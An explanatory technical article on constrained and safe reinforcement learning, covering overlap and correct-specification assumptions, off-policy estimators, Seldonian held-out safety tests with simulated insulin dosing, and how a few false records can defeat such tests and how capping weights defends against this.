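# Safety guarantees from constrained reinforcement learning, and the overlap and correct-specification assumptions behind them

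## What a constrained policy promises, and what it assumes

Constrained policy learning, a branch of statistics and machine learning, aims to choose a rule for action that does as much good as possible while keeping some measured harm or cost under a limit. Constrained reinforcement learning is the version for sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation for the next. A typical task is to decide which patients should get a drug that helps most people but gives some of them side effects, using only records of how doctors prescribed it in the past. Many of these methods come with a mathematical proof that the chosen rule will stay within the limit. The proofs depend on conditions about the data and the fitted models, chiefly overlap (the data contain the actions the new rule would take) and correct specification (the models can represent the truth).

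### Policies, welfare and limits

A policy is a rule that maps what the decision-maker knows about a person or situation to an action. It may involve chance: "give this patient the drug with probability 0.4" is a policy. Write $x$ for the known facts, $a$ for the action and $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy picks $a$ when the facts are $x$. The welfare of the policy, $V(\pi)$, is the average outcome it produces in a population, with higher values better. Its cost, $C(\pi)$, is the average of whatever harm or expense the designer chose to measure. The constraint is a limit $d$ on that average, and the problem becomes

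$$\max_{\pi}\; V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d.$$

The constraint limits only the harm that is measured. A limit on nausea does not limit liver damage unless somebody has recorded liver damage and added a second constraint.

The solution is simple when the choice is whether to treat. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026) considers a public employment agency that has a training programme but too little money to enrol everyone. Let $\tau(x)$ be the average gain from treating people with characteristics $x$, and $c(x)$ the cost of treating them. With a budget limit alone, the best policy treats those for whom $\tau(x)-\lambda c(x)\ge 0$, where $\lambda$ is the shadow price of the limit, or the extra welfare that one more unit of budget would add.

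For example, a population might consist of two equally large groups, A and B. In A, a treatment raises the outcome by 0.30 on average and causes side effects in 10% of the people who take it. In B, the gain is 0.20 and the side-effect rate is 30%. Nobody gets the side effect without the treatment, and the limit on the overall side-effect rate is 0.11. Treating everyone in A adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to the overall rate. The remaining 0.06 is enough to treat 40% of B, since 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.06. The total gain is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.19. The shadow price is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. At that price B is exactly at the threshold, so the best policy chooses which members of B to treat by lottery. A deterministic policy based only on group membership could treat only A, for a total gain of 0.15.

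### Decisions that follow one another

Insulin doses, ventilator settings and the turns of a conversation come in sequence. The standard model for such problems with limits is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999 and which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe in detail. At each step $t$ the process is in a state $s_t$, and the policy picks an action $a_t$. The action brings a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and the process moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later steps count. The problem is

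$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that may happen under the policy. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. With a single step the CMDP shrinks to the earlier problem.

Altman showed that if some policy can meet the limits of a finite CMDP, then there is an optimal policy that does not change over time, though it may have to randomise for the same reason that B needed a lottery. A linear program can find this policy when the process is small and its probabilities are known. With large models, engineers usually turn the limit into an adjustable penalty on the reward.

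### Four promises under the word "safe"

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning use "safe" in at least four different senses. A policy can be safe in one sense but not another, so readers of a safety claim need to know which sense the proof covers.

The most common guarantee is that the average cost stays under the limit, $C(\pi)\le d$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field's constraints into seven formulations and say this one is popular because it is convenient, since the average cost has the same mathematical form as the average reward. However, it does not limit the cost of any individual run. An average of one episode of low blood sugar per patient per month could mean that nine patients in ten have none and the tenth has ten. Stricter formulations in the survey limit the probability that a run ever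 enters an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay under the limit in every run or at every step. When the cost counts visits to unsafe states, limiting its average also limits the probability of entering one, because the probability of at least one unsafe visit cannot exceed the expected number of visits. For example, if a designer holds the expected number to 0.05, at most 5% of runs will include an unsafe visit.

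A different promise is that the new policy is no worse than current practice. With $\pi_0$ for the existing policy, $\zeta$ for a tolerated shortfall and $\delta$ for a tolerated chance of failure, the statement is

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi)\ge V(\pi_0)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Researchers call this safe policy improvement. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that it does not bound actual safety, because it assumes the old policy was safe. In the two-group example, a clinic that treats all of A and nobody in B has a welfare gain of 0.15 and a side-effect rate of 5%. If it moves to the optimum, the welfare gain rises to 0.19, so the new policy counts as an improvement, but side effects more than double. Galesloot and colleagues would add a shield. The designer lists the unsafe states, and the algorithm computes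 from the data a worst-case probability of reaching them and bars actions for which that probability is too high. The shield requires knowledge of which states are unsafe and which moves between states are possible.

A good average outcome can also conceal harm to some people. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that helps 60% of a group and hurts the other 40% by the same amount. A policy that maximises welfare would treat everyone. They therefore limit the harm rate, the probability that the policy treats a person who ends up worse off than without treatment. If $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a person's outcomes with and without treatment, the guarantee is $\Pr\big(\text{treated and } Y(1)<Y(0)\big)\le\alpha$.

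The remaining promise is safety during training. A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error, and its trials can affect real objects and sometimes people. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged and may break the limit before then. Their own method, designed for robots and other physical systems, aims to keep the limit in every training episode, $C(\pi_n)\le d$ for all $n$. This limit applies to each episode's expected cost, so the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the harder problem in which the constraint must hold with probability one even during training.

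Safety from the first episode has to come from prior knowledge, because there are no data yet. Vignola and colleagues assume a starting model of the system whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that keeps its cost under the limit, with some margin, in every system the starting model allows. Their theorem gives the number of simulated versions of the system that the algorithm must check, which can be very large. They report that far fewer were enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those results.

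### What "with probability 1 − δ" covers

A finite-sample guarantee holds at the actual size of the dataset. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh present an algorithm that lets the user choose a performance floor and a number $\delta$, and that returns a policy below the floor with probability at most $\delta$. This probability is over random draws of the dataset. If a hundred clinics each collect their own records and run the algorithm with $\delta=0.05$, on average at most five will deploy a policy below the floor, and that policy will apply to every patient at those clinics.

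Guarantees of this kind require a lot of data. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which states that a frequency observed in $N$ records lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ of the true probability, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Estimating one probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 records of the same action in the same state. If the model contains a thousand such probabilities and all the estimates must hold together, it takes about 53,000 records for each combination of state and action. A common compromise is to let the new policy depart from the old one only where an action occurs often enough in the data. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed that one group of algorithms of this kind, which had been claimed to be provably safe, was not. They corrected the algorithms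 so that the proof holds, but found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

Asymptotic guarantees are easier to obtain, but they hold only in the limit of infinite data, and in practice analysts use them as if they had enough. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, remark that it can be hard to know beforehand whether they do. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019) reports a test on 40 datasets where the true value of a new policy was known. Of 2,400 standard 95% intervals, only about 90 to 92% contained that value. In the experiments of *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), asymptotic intervals could be too optimistic with around 200 recorded trajectories or fewer. An error rate of 8 to 10% instead of the expected 5% is tolerable in many reports on advertising, but much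 less so in a test that decides whether a dosing rule goes live.

For the same algorithm, Jin and Egami obtain a finite-sample guarantee when the data come from a randomised trial, but only an asymptotic one when they come from ordinary records. In both cases, $\delta$ leaves out the chance that the assumptions are false.

### Overlap, unconfoundedness and correct specification

The logging policy, $\mu$, is the rule (human or automatic) that chose the actions in the recorded data. The probability $\mu(a\mid x)$ that it takes action $a$ in situation $x$ is the propensity. Overlap is the condition that every action the new policy may take had a propensity safely above zero: there is some $\eta>0$ such that

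$$\mu(a\mid x)\ge\eta\quad\text{whenever}\quad \pi(a\mid x)>0.$$

The overlap assumption is sometimes called positivity, and in sequential problems it is usually called coverage. If doctors never gave a drug to patients with kidney disease, we cannot learn from their records how such patients respond to it.

Unconfoundedness is the condition that nothing unrecorded influenced both the logged action and the outcome. For a treatment $A$ that someone either gets or does not get,

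$$(Y(0),Y(1))\perp A\mid X,$$

which means that among people with the same recorded facts $X$, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared either way. A doctor who withholds a drug because a patient looks frail, and does not write that down, breaks the condition. The drug will then seem better than it is, because frail patients are scarce among those who took it.

An analyst's model is correctly specified if $f^*\in\mathcal F$, where $f^*(x,a)$ is the true average outcome of action $a$ in situation $x$ and $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions that the fitting procedure can return. If side effects rise with dose and then level off, but $\mathcal F$ contains only straight lines, no amount of data will produce the right curve. The same condition can apply to models of costs, propensities or long-run value. The bounded error that Vignola and colleagues assume for their starting model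 is another instance.

A randomised trial ensures overlap and unconfoundedness by design for the actions it tried. With ordinary records, an analyst has to argue for both. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes how including more facts in $x$ leaves less room for hidden influences but makes overlap harder to satisfy. For example, once $x$ includes severity, the analyst may find that every severe case got the drug, leaving no untreated severe cases for comparison.

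Overlap can also be only partly checked from data. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) distinguishes practical overlap, which is what a sample and its fitted propensities show, from structural positivity, which is a property of the process that assigned the treatment. In its example of 1,566 people, the fitted propensities run from 0.044 to 0.759, and both groups are well represented across most of that range. This is reassuring but proves nothing about the assignment process. Similarly, sparse data in part of a sample may be due to chance rather than to a rule in that process.

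The overlap requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of steps grows. Suppose the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy always chooses one particular action. After ten steps, on average only one recorded trajectory in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout; after twenty, about one in a million does. Methods that compare states instead of whole trajectories do better, but they still need records of the states the new policy leads to. van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) stress in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* that randomisation does not supply these records. A one-month trial of a recommendation system randomises who gets it, but includes nobody who has used it for a year. Finding the best policy also requires broader coverage than evaluating a given one.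 *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluation needs coverage only along the path of the policy being tested, whereas the search needs it along the path of the best policy, which is not yet known.

Correct specification can partly compensate for missing overlap, because an analyst can use a model that is correct everywhere to extrapolate from states and actions with data to those without. Van der Laan and colleagues restrict the form of the function that gives the long-run value of each state and action. When the restriction is correct, their estimates depend less on overlap. When it is wrong, the method still estimates a well-defined quantity, the value under the closest approximation the model allows. How near that is to the true value depends on how good the approximation is, which analysts cannot check from the data where there are no records.

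### Evaluating a policy from old records

Before deploying a new policy, we have to estimate its welfare and cost from records made under the old one. Each record contains a situation $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ that followed, but not what would have followed from another action. Dudík and colleagues describe two standard ways to handle this missing information for single-step decisions.

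Importance weighting re-weights the records until they resemble what the new policy would have done. Each record gets the importance weight

$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)},\qquad \hat V_{\text{weight}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,y_i .$$

If doctors gave the drug to one in ten patients of some kind and the new policy would give it to all of them, each treated record of that kind counts ten times. The method doesn't require a model of the outcome, but it does require correct propensities, which are the probabilities that doctors gave each treatment to each kind of patient. Its estimates are also unstable, because a few records with large weights can dominate the sum.

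The alternative is to fit an outcome model $\hat f(x,a)$ and average its predictions over the actions that the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{model}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat f(x_i,a).$$

This method is much steadier, but its bias equals the model's average error over the new policy's actions, and the model is ordinarily fitted mostly to the old policy's actions. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) is about a language model that writes $N$ answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. On a set of school mathematics problems, intervals from misspecified outcome models never contained the true value. This also happened with two other reward functions trained separately from the score.

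The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model makes on the actual records:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\hat f(x_i,a)+w_i\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The corrections average out to zero if the outcome model is right, and they remove the outcome model's error if the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average product of the outcome model's error and the relative error of the propensities. If the outcome model is off by 0.10 and the propensities are off by a fifth, the bias is at most 0.02. All three formulas estimate $C(\pi)$ when the outcome is replaced by the cost.

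Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public classification datasets, hiding every outcome except that of one randomly chosen action. They could therefore compare each estimate with the policy's true value, and the propensities were known exactly. A linear outcome model alone was badly biased. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimate were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate had the smaller overall error. They add that quite often neither model is accurate in practice. The bias then depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is smaller but not zero. The guarantee that the estimate is valid if either model is right still assumes overlap, because the correction can only use records that exist.

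### Effective sample size

Weighting costs information, and a formula that goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish measures how much:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. A hundred records with equal weights have an effective size of 100. If one of them carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective size is about 4. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives the formula $\text{ESS}/n=1/(1+\text{CV}^2)$, where n is the number of records and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

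Effective sample sizes can be very low in practice. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates a learned treatment policy on a stroke registry. In one analysis, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was about $10^{15}$. The paper cites 10% of the sample as a common minimum. In the language-model study, the effective size fell from 3,973 questions when the model wrote one answer to about 25 when it picked the best of 256, and to about 10 at 512. That study also used a selection step meant to let through only safe improvements. When this step relied on the doubly robust estimate, extending the range to 512 roughly doubled the harm that remained, from 0.12 to 0.24 with one language model and from 0.14 to 0.33 with another. With plain importance weighting, the harm stayed at 0.00 and 0.01. The doubly robust estimate probably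 did worse because it falls back on its outcome model when few records carry any weight.

Policies that don't randomize are the most vulnerable to poor overlap. As *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) explains, such a policy gives every record a weight of either 0 or $1/\mu(a\mid x)$, so the nonzero weights are extreme wherever the old policy rarely took the action the new policy chooses. Where the old policy never took that action, there are no records to weight.

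### The two groups with no treated records in B

That last case is the dangerous one, and the effective sample size does not detect it. In the example of groups A and B, the 1,000 available records might come from a clinic that treated half of A at random and nobody in B. The plan is still to treat all of A and 40% of B. The treated records in A get a weight of 2, the untreated ones in A a weight of 0, and the 500 records in B, all untreated, a weight of 0.6. The effective sample size is 542, which seems adequate. If the clinic had treated 1% of B, about five people, each of them would have a weight of 40 and the effective sample size would fall to about 109. The effective sample size is therefore about five times higher when the data contain no information on the effect of treating B. The average weight reveals the problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.8. The missing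 0.2 is the share of the whole population that the plan would treat in B.

The 30% side-effect rate for B must then have come from a model, perhaps a regression on the treated members of A that extends a trend with age to the older people in B. Suppose the true rate in B is 50%. Importance weighting puts the plan's overall side-effect rate at 0.05, because it has no treated members of B to count. The outcome model gives 0.11, exactly the limit, and so does the doubly robust estimate, because B has no treated records to correct the model. In use, the policy causes side effects in 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.15 of the population.

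If the regression had been correctly specified, the true rate would have been 0.11, with or without overlap. The best policy, if the analyst had known the real rate in B, would have treated 24% of that group, for a total gain of 0.174. *DOLCE* (2025) calls the bias in such cases irreducible and notes that the usual remedy, trimming away the unsupported cases, changes the population under study. Here, trimming would limit the answer to A. A hundred times as many records from the same clinic would narrow the confidence interval around 0.11 but would not move the estimate closer to 0.15. Without the regression, the analyst could conclude from the records only that the plan's side-effect rate is between 0.05 and 0.25.

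## Insulin dosing and the held-out safety test

The clinic in the example of groups A and B never treated anyone in B, so its records could not show what the treatment does there. The designer of an insulin pump can avoid such a gap by having the pump vary its settings at random and log the probability of each choice. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin before meals, and a bolus calculator works out how much. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* of diabetes treatment, a tutorial for a software library from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses this formula:

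$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}+\frac{\text{blood glucose}-\text{target}}{CF}.$$

$CR$ is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and $CF$ is how far one unit lowers blood glucose, in mg/dL. Both differ from person to person. Suppose someone with a glucose level of 180 and a target of 108 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With $CR=10$ and $CF=20$, the dose is $60/10 + (180-108)/20 = 9.6$ units. Changing $CR$ to 5 raises it to 15.6 units. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death within hours. A learning algorithm could tune the two settings to one person's records, but we would need to be confident that it will not make hypoglycaemia more common.

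### Searching on one part of the records and testing on the other

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas and colleagues obtain that confidence from a test on records that the search for a new policy has not touched. Given the old records, a performance floor and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It puts one fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
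2. It searches the training set for a single candidate policy. The search takes into account how many records the test will use, and predicts which policies would pass. Among those it picks the one with the best predicted performance.
3. It uses the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. If the bound is above the floor, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in place.

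Splitting the data avoids a multiple-comparisons problem. If twenty harmful policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass in 64% of datasets. An algorithm that tested every policy it considered would therefore fail far more often than $\delta$ allows. Testing only one candidate, on fresh records, gives a harmful policy just one chance to pass by luck. Conformal methods hold back data for a similar reason when they calibrate a threshold. Researchers have since applied the held-out test to language models.

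The guarantee comes entirely from step 3. If the search uses a crude or wrong model of the patient, the candidate usually fails the test and the dosing stays the same.

When records are scarce, the search often finds a policy that looks excellent on the few training records but then fails the held-out safety test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the candidate policy $\pi$ with the old policy $\pi_0$ to get $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_0$, and choosing $\alpha$ by cross-validation. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. Mixing also keeps importance weights down. The largest possible weight for that action falls from 1/0.4 = 2.5 to 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

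### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas et al. (2019), writing in *Science*, turned this scheme into a general framework. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An algorithm $a$ takes a dataset $D$ and returns a solution $a(D)$, and the user supplies a measure $g$ that is positive when the solution behaves undesirably. The algorithm is Seldonian if

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

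In ordinary machine learning, the designer defines a good solution and the algorithm searches for one. Here the requirement applies to the algorithm itself, over all the datasets it might receive. The designer has to build an algorithm that meets it before knowing which harm the user will specify.

The user doesn't need to know what causes the harm. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a medical researcher who labels the blood sugar traces that drop below the threshold for hypoglycaemia. The page also explains that "no solution found" has to be a possible answer because a user may ask for something impossible, such as meeting several conflicting definitions of fairness, or for near-certainty from very little data.

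For insulin, the measure compares the new policy with the old one:

$$g(\pi)=H(\pi)-H(\pi_0),$$

where $H$ is the expected amount of hypoglycaemia in a day. This is safe policy improvement with a harm in place of welfare. If a patient's current settings cause two episodes a week, the new settings may cause two a week as well.

### What happened to the simulated patients

The patients in these experiments were all simulated. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a preprint that preceded the *Science* article, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) used a detailed simulator of human metabolism. A policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and each day counted as one record. They compared their algorithm with a similar standard algorithm that also penalised hypoglycaemia in its reward function but had no safety test.

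In 200 trials, the standard algorithm changed the policy every time and often chose one that increased hypoglycaemia. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data. No failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, so this is decent evidence that the test works when its assumptions hold. They hold in a simulator, where the virtual patient responds to insulin the same way on the last day as on the first. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to try the algorithm on real people.

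The comparison also shows why a penalty is a poor substitute for a constraint. The standard algorithm's reward already penalised hypoglycaemia, but a penalty only trades hypoglycaemia off against high blood sugar, and the algorithm acted on its estimates of both without checking how uncertain they were.

The later tutorial from the Seldonian Toolkit describes a smaller version of the experiment in more detail. It uses one of 30 virtual patients, chosen for their relatively stable blood sugar. For many of the others, every reasonable pair of settings drove blood sugar to physically impossible levels within a few hours. An imaginary physician allows $CR$ between 5 and 15 and $CF$ between 15 and 25, and the pump draws a random pair from these ranges every morning. The algorithm then looks for a smaller square of settings, with a third of the area, that brings blood sugar closer to the target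 without more hypoglycaemia.

In 100 trials with $\delta=0.05$, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a square that broke the constraint. A version without the constraint or the test sometimes did, even with 100 days of data. The Seldonian algorithm began to find solutions with about 15 days of data, but it needed about 1,000 days to find one every time. A patient with two months of records might well get "no solution found".

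Two details make the task easier than it would be in a clinic. First, the constraint compares the new settings with the hypoglycaemia score of the old ones, which the tutorial estimated from 5,000 simulated days, or almost 14 years. A real patient's baseline would have to come from the same short record as everything else, which would add error. Second, the designers had to fix the size of the new square in advance. When they let the search choose the size, it kept shrinking the square until only a few recorded days that looked very good were left inside.

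### Why the test needs propensities but no model of the patient

The test estimates the performance of a new policy by importance weighting. When a record contains a sequence of decisions, its weight is the probability of the whole sequence under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Write $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ for the chance that the patient's body moves from one state to the next after a given dose, and $p(s_1)$ for the chance of the starting state. Then

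$$w=\frac{p(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_1)\prod_t \mu(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The terms describing the patient's body are the same in the numerator and denominator of each weight, so they cancel. The weighted average of the outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of what the new policy would achieve, however complicated the patient's metabolism is. This method doesn't require an outcome model, so there is no risk of misspecifying one.

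The propensities do not cancel, so they must be known or estimated. If a pump draws its settings from a known distribution, the propensities are known exactly, and unconfoundedness holds because only the draw decides the setting. A doctor's prescriptions provide neither exact propensities nor unconfoundedness. An analyst would have to estimate the propensities, and the model used to do so would have to be correctly specified. Errors in the estimated weights also compound, so weights that are 5% too high at each step are 63% too high after ten steps.

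Most people use a bolus calculator with fixed settings, so their records have no overlap with other settings. To get the guarantee, a patient has to spend weeks or months using settings chosen at random from a range that a doctor considers acceptable. The new policy can only use settings from that range.

### What each further decision costs

Even with known propensities, the test needs a bound on how far the weighted average may be from the truth. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the largest possible weight is $W$, the weighted costs lie between 0 and $W$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true cost exceeds the estimate by no more than

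$$W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 test records and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is about $0.039\times W$. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy always picks one of them, $W$ doubles with each step.

| Decisions in a record | Largest weight $W$ | Margin with 1,000 records | Records needed for a margin of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
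| 1 | 2 | 0.08 | about 940 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.15 | about 3,700 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.31 | about 15,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.24 | about 240,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 40 | about 245 million |

A cost between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so a margin of 1.24 or 40 is uninformative. The test would reject every candidate, including the good ones. As overlap weakens, the method therefore becomes too strict to use before it risks accepting an unsafe candidate.

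The insulin tutorial avoids the problem by treating a whole day as one decision. The pump draws $CR$ and $CF$ in the morning, and the formula uses them to calculate the dose for every meal that day. Under plain importance weighting, a day whose settings fall inside the new square would count three times and any other day would count zero, so $W$ is 3. If the pump drew new settings before each of three meals, and the new policy confined each draw to a third of the range, $W$ would be 27.

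### When the old policy never took the action

Where there is no overlap, the effect on the test depends on whether the test counts harms or their absence. Thomas and colleagues note that importance weighting then underestimates the new policy's performance. They scale performance to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing cases count as 0, the worst possible score. This underestimate can only make the test harder to pass.

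An underestimate of harm has the opposite effect. In the example of groups A and B, weighted side effects came to 0.05, so the plan would easily have passed its limit of 0.11 given enough records. If the analyst instead scores people who had no side effects, the score is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, because the weights average only 0.8. That score allows for a side-effect rate of 0.25, which is above the limit, so the plan fails, as it should.

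So a designer who wants the test to fail safely should score the absence of harm, with zero for the worst outcome. This choice sacrifices only some precision when overlap holds, and it makes a large difference when overlap fails unnoticed.

### Tighter bounds

Hoeffding's bound covers the worst case, in which outcomes vary as widely as possible between 0 and $W$. Actual weighted outcomes are mostly zero with a few large values, and their variance grows with $W$, while the worst-case variance grows with $W^2$. Thomas and colleagues compare three bounds that use the observed spread.

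The first is a concentration inequality that adds no assumptions. It also caps very large weighted outcomes, which is valid for a lower bound on performance because a cap can only reduce the average. Without the cap, this kind of inequality needs about 1.3 million records to bring the margin for ten decisions down to 0.08 when nine in ten outcomes are harm-free. That is far fewer than 245 million, but still far more than any patient will have.

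The second is Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, and the third is a bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of the average by drawing 2,000 new samples from the data. Both give narrower margins, but their error rates can exceed $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm "safe" only if it uses the concentration inequality, and "semi-safe" if it uses either of the other two. They tested all three on random numbers with a long upper tail, which importance-weighted outcomes usually have. Over 100,000 trials with a nominal 5% error rate, the concentration inequality made no errors. The t-test's error rate was low with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

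The bootstrap can work with much less data than the concentration inequality. On Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, the concentration inequality could produce a safe improvement with 900 recorded runs, or 400 with cross-validation. Across the three test problems, the bootstrap sometimes needed as few as 50. The share of policies wrongly declared safe was zero in two of the problems and below 0.6% in Mountain Car. These low error rates were observed, not proven, because the experiments repeated the procedure and reused old test records, which the proof does not strictly allow after the first policy change.

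The t-test is cautious here only because it bounds performance from below. It can fail badly when applied directly to harms. With ten decisions, 1,000 records and a new policy that harms 10% of people, on average one record matches the new policy at every decision. In about 91% of datasets, no matching record contains a harm, so the estimated harm, its estimated variance and the margin are all zero, and the t-test would pass the policy with apparent certainty.

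### Patients who change

All of these bounds depend on the future resembling the past. Thomas and colleagues say their guarantees are only approximate if the starting conditions or the way the world responds to actions drift over time. They add that the error from the t-test's assumption of a normal distribution may be minor compared with the error from such drift.

Splitting the data does not help, because both parts come from the same period. A patient who later gains weight, takes up running or falls ill will respond differently to the same dose, and neither the training set nor the test set will reflect that change. More data can make this worse. A thousand days of records give the test enough power to approve a policy, but the oldest records describe the patient almost three years ago. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day to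 keep up with change. Companies with millions of visitors have enough data to do that, but a single patient produces only one record a day.

A related problem arises when a policy is used on new patients. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, benchmarked several safe learning algorithms on a diabetes simulator. Policies that kept to their limits in training frequently broke safety requirements on new patients. This is only indirect evidence about the held-out test, because these algorithms enforce constraints during training and do not rely on that test. But the test's guarantee also applies only to the patient or patients the records came from. Kwon and colleagues restored safety with a filter that blocks dangerous doses as they come up. Unlike the held-out test, the filter needs an accurate learned model of how the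 patient responds.

### One false record

The proof also assumes that the records are true. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) examines how many false records it would take to get a harmful policy through the test. The attacker knows everything about the test and can add records but not remove any. The best attack is to add a false record in which an action that the old policy rarely takes, and the new policy would take far more often, led to a perfect outcome, because that record has the largest possible weight and the best possible score.

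In the diabetes simulation, the old policy had a true performance of 0.218 and the new one 0.145, so the new policy should fail the safety test. When the test used weighted importance sampling, which divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, adding one false record to the 1,500 genuine ones raised the probability of passing from about 0% to about 100%. Because the divided weights add up to 1, a record with an enormous weight takes nearly all of the total, and the estimate moves close to that record's score of 1.

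With ordinary importance weighting, it took 49 false records out of 1,549, or 3.2%. The figure was the same in a simple grid game, and the reason is visible in the formula. With $k$ false records added to $n$ genuine ones, the false records raise the estimate by about $W\,k/(n+k)$, while Hoeffding's margin subtracts $W\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2(n+k))}$. When $W$ is very large, the attacker wins roughly when

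$$k>\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(n+k)\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For $n=1{,}500$ and $\delta=0.05$, the smallest such $k$ is 49. Ordinary weighting took longer to fail because its margin was so wide that hardly any policy could have passed. Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding from this result that ordinary weighting is the more robust method.

Few hospitals need to worry about an attacker who knows this much, and random errors would seldom distort the safety test as badly. Still, Ozisik and Thomas point out that 49 records could be a morning's data from a misconfigured insulin pump. They also note that an analyst cannot simply delete suspicious records, because a false record of this kind looks just like a real rare event, and rare events often matter for safety.

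Their repair, Panacea, caps the weights. The user states the maximum number of false records and how much they may raise the bound, and a formula gives the cap. For 1,500 genuine records, up to five false ones, $\delta=0.05$ and a permitted rise of 0.05, the cap for ordinary weights is about 15. The new policy must then beat the old one by an additional 0.05 to count as safe. In the experiments, ordinary weighting with a permitted rise of 0.1 kept the harmful policy out at every number of false records tried, up to 150. With weighted importance sampling and a permitted rise of 0.01, the diabetes test withstood 64 false records and failed at 65, whereas before the cap it had failed with one.

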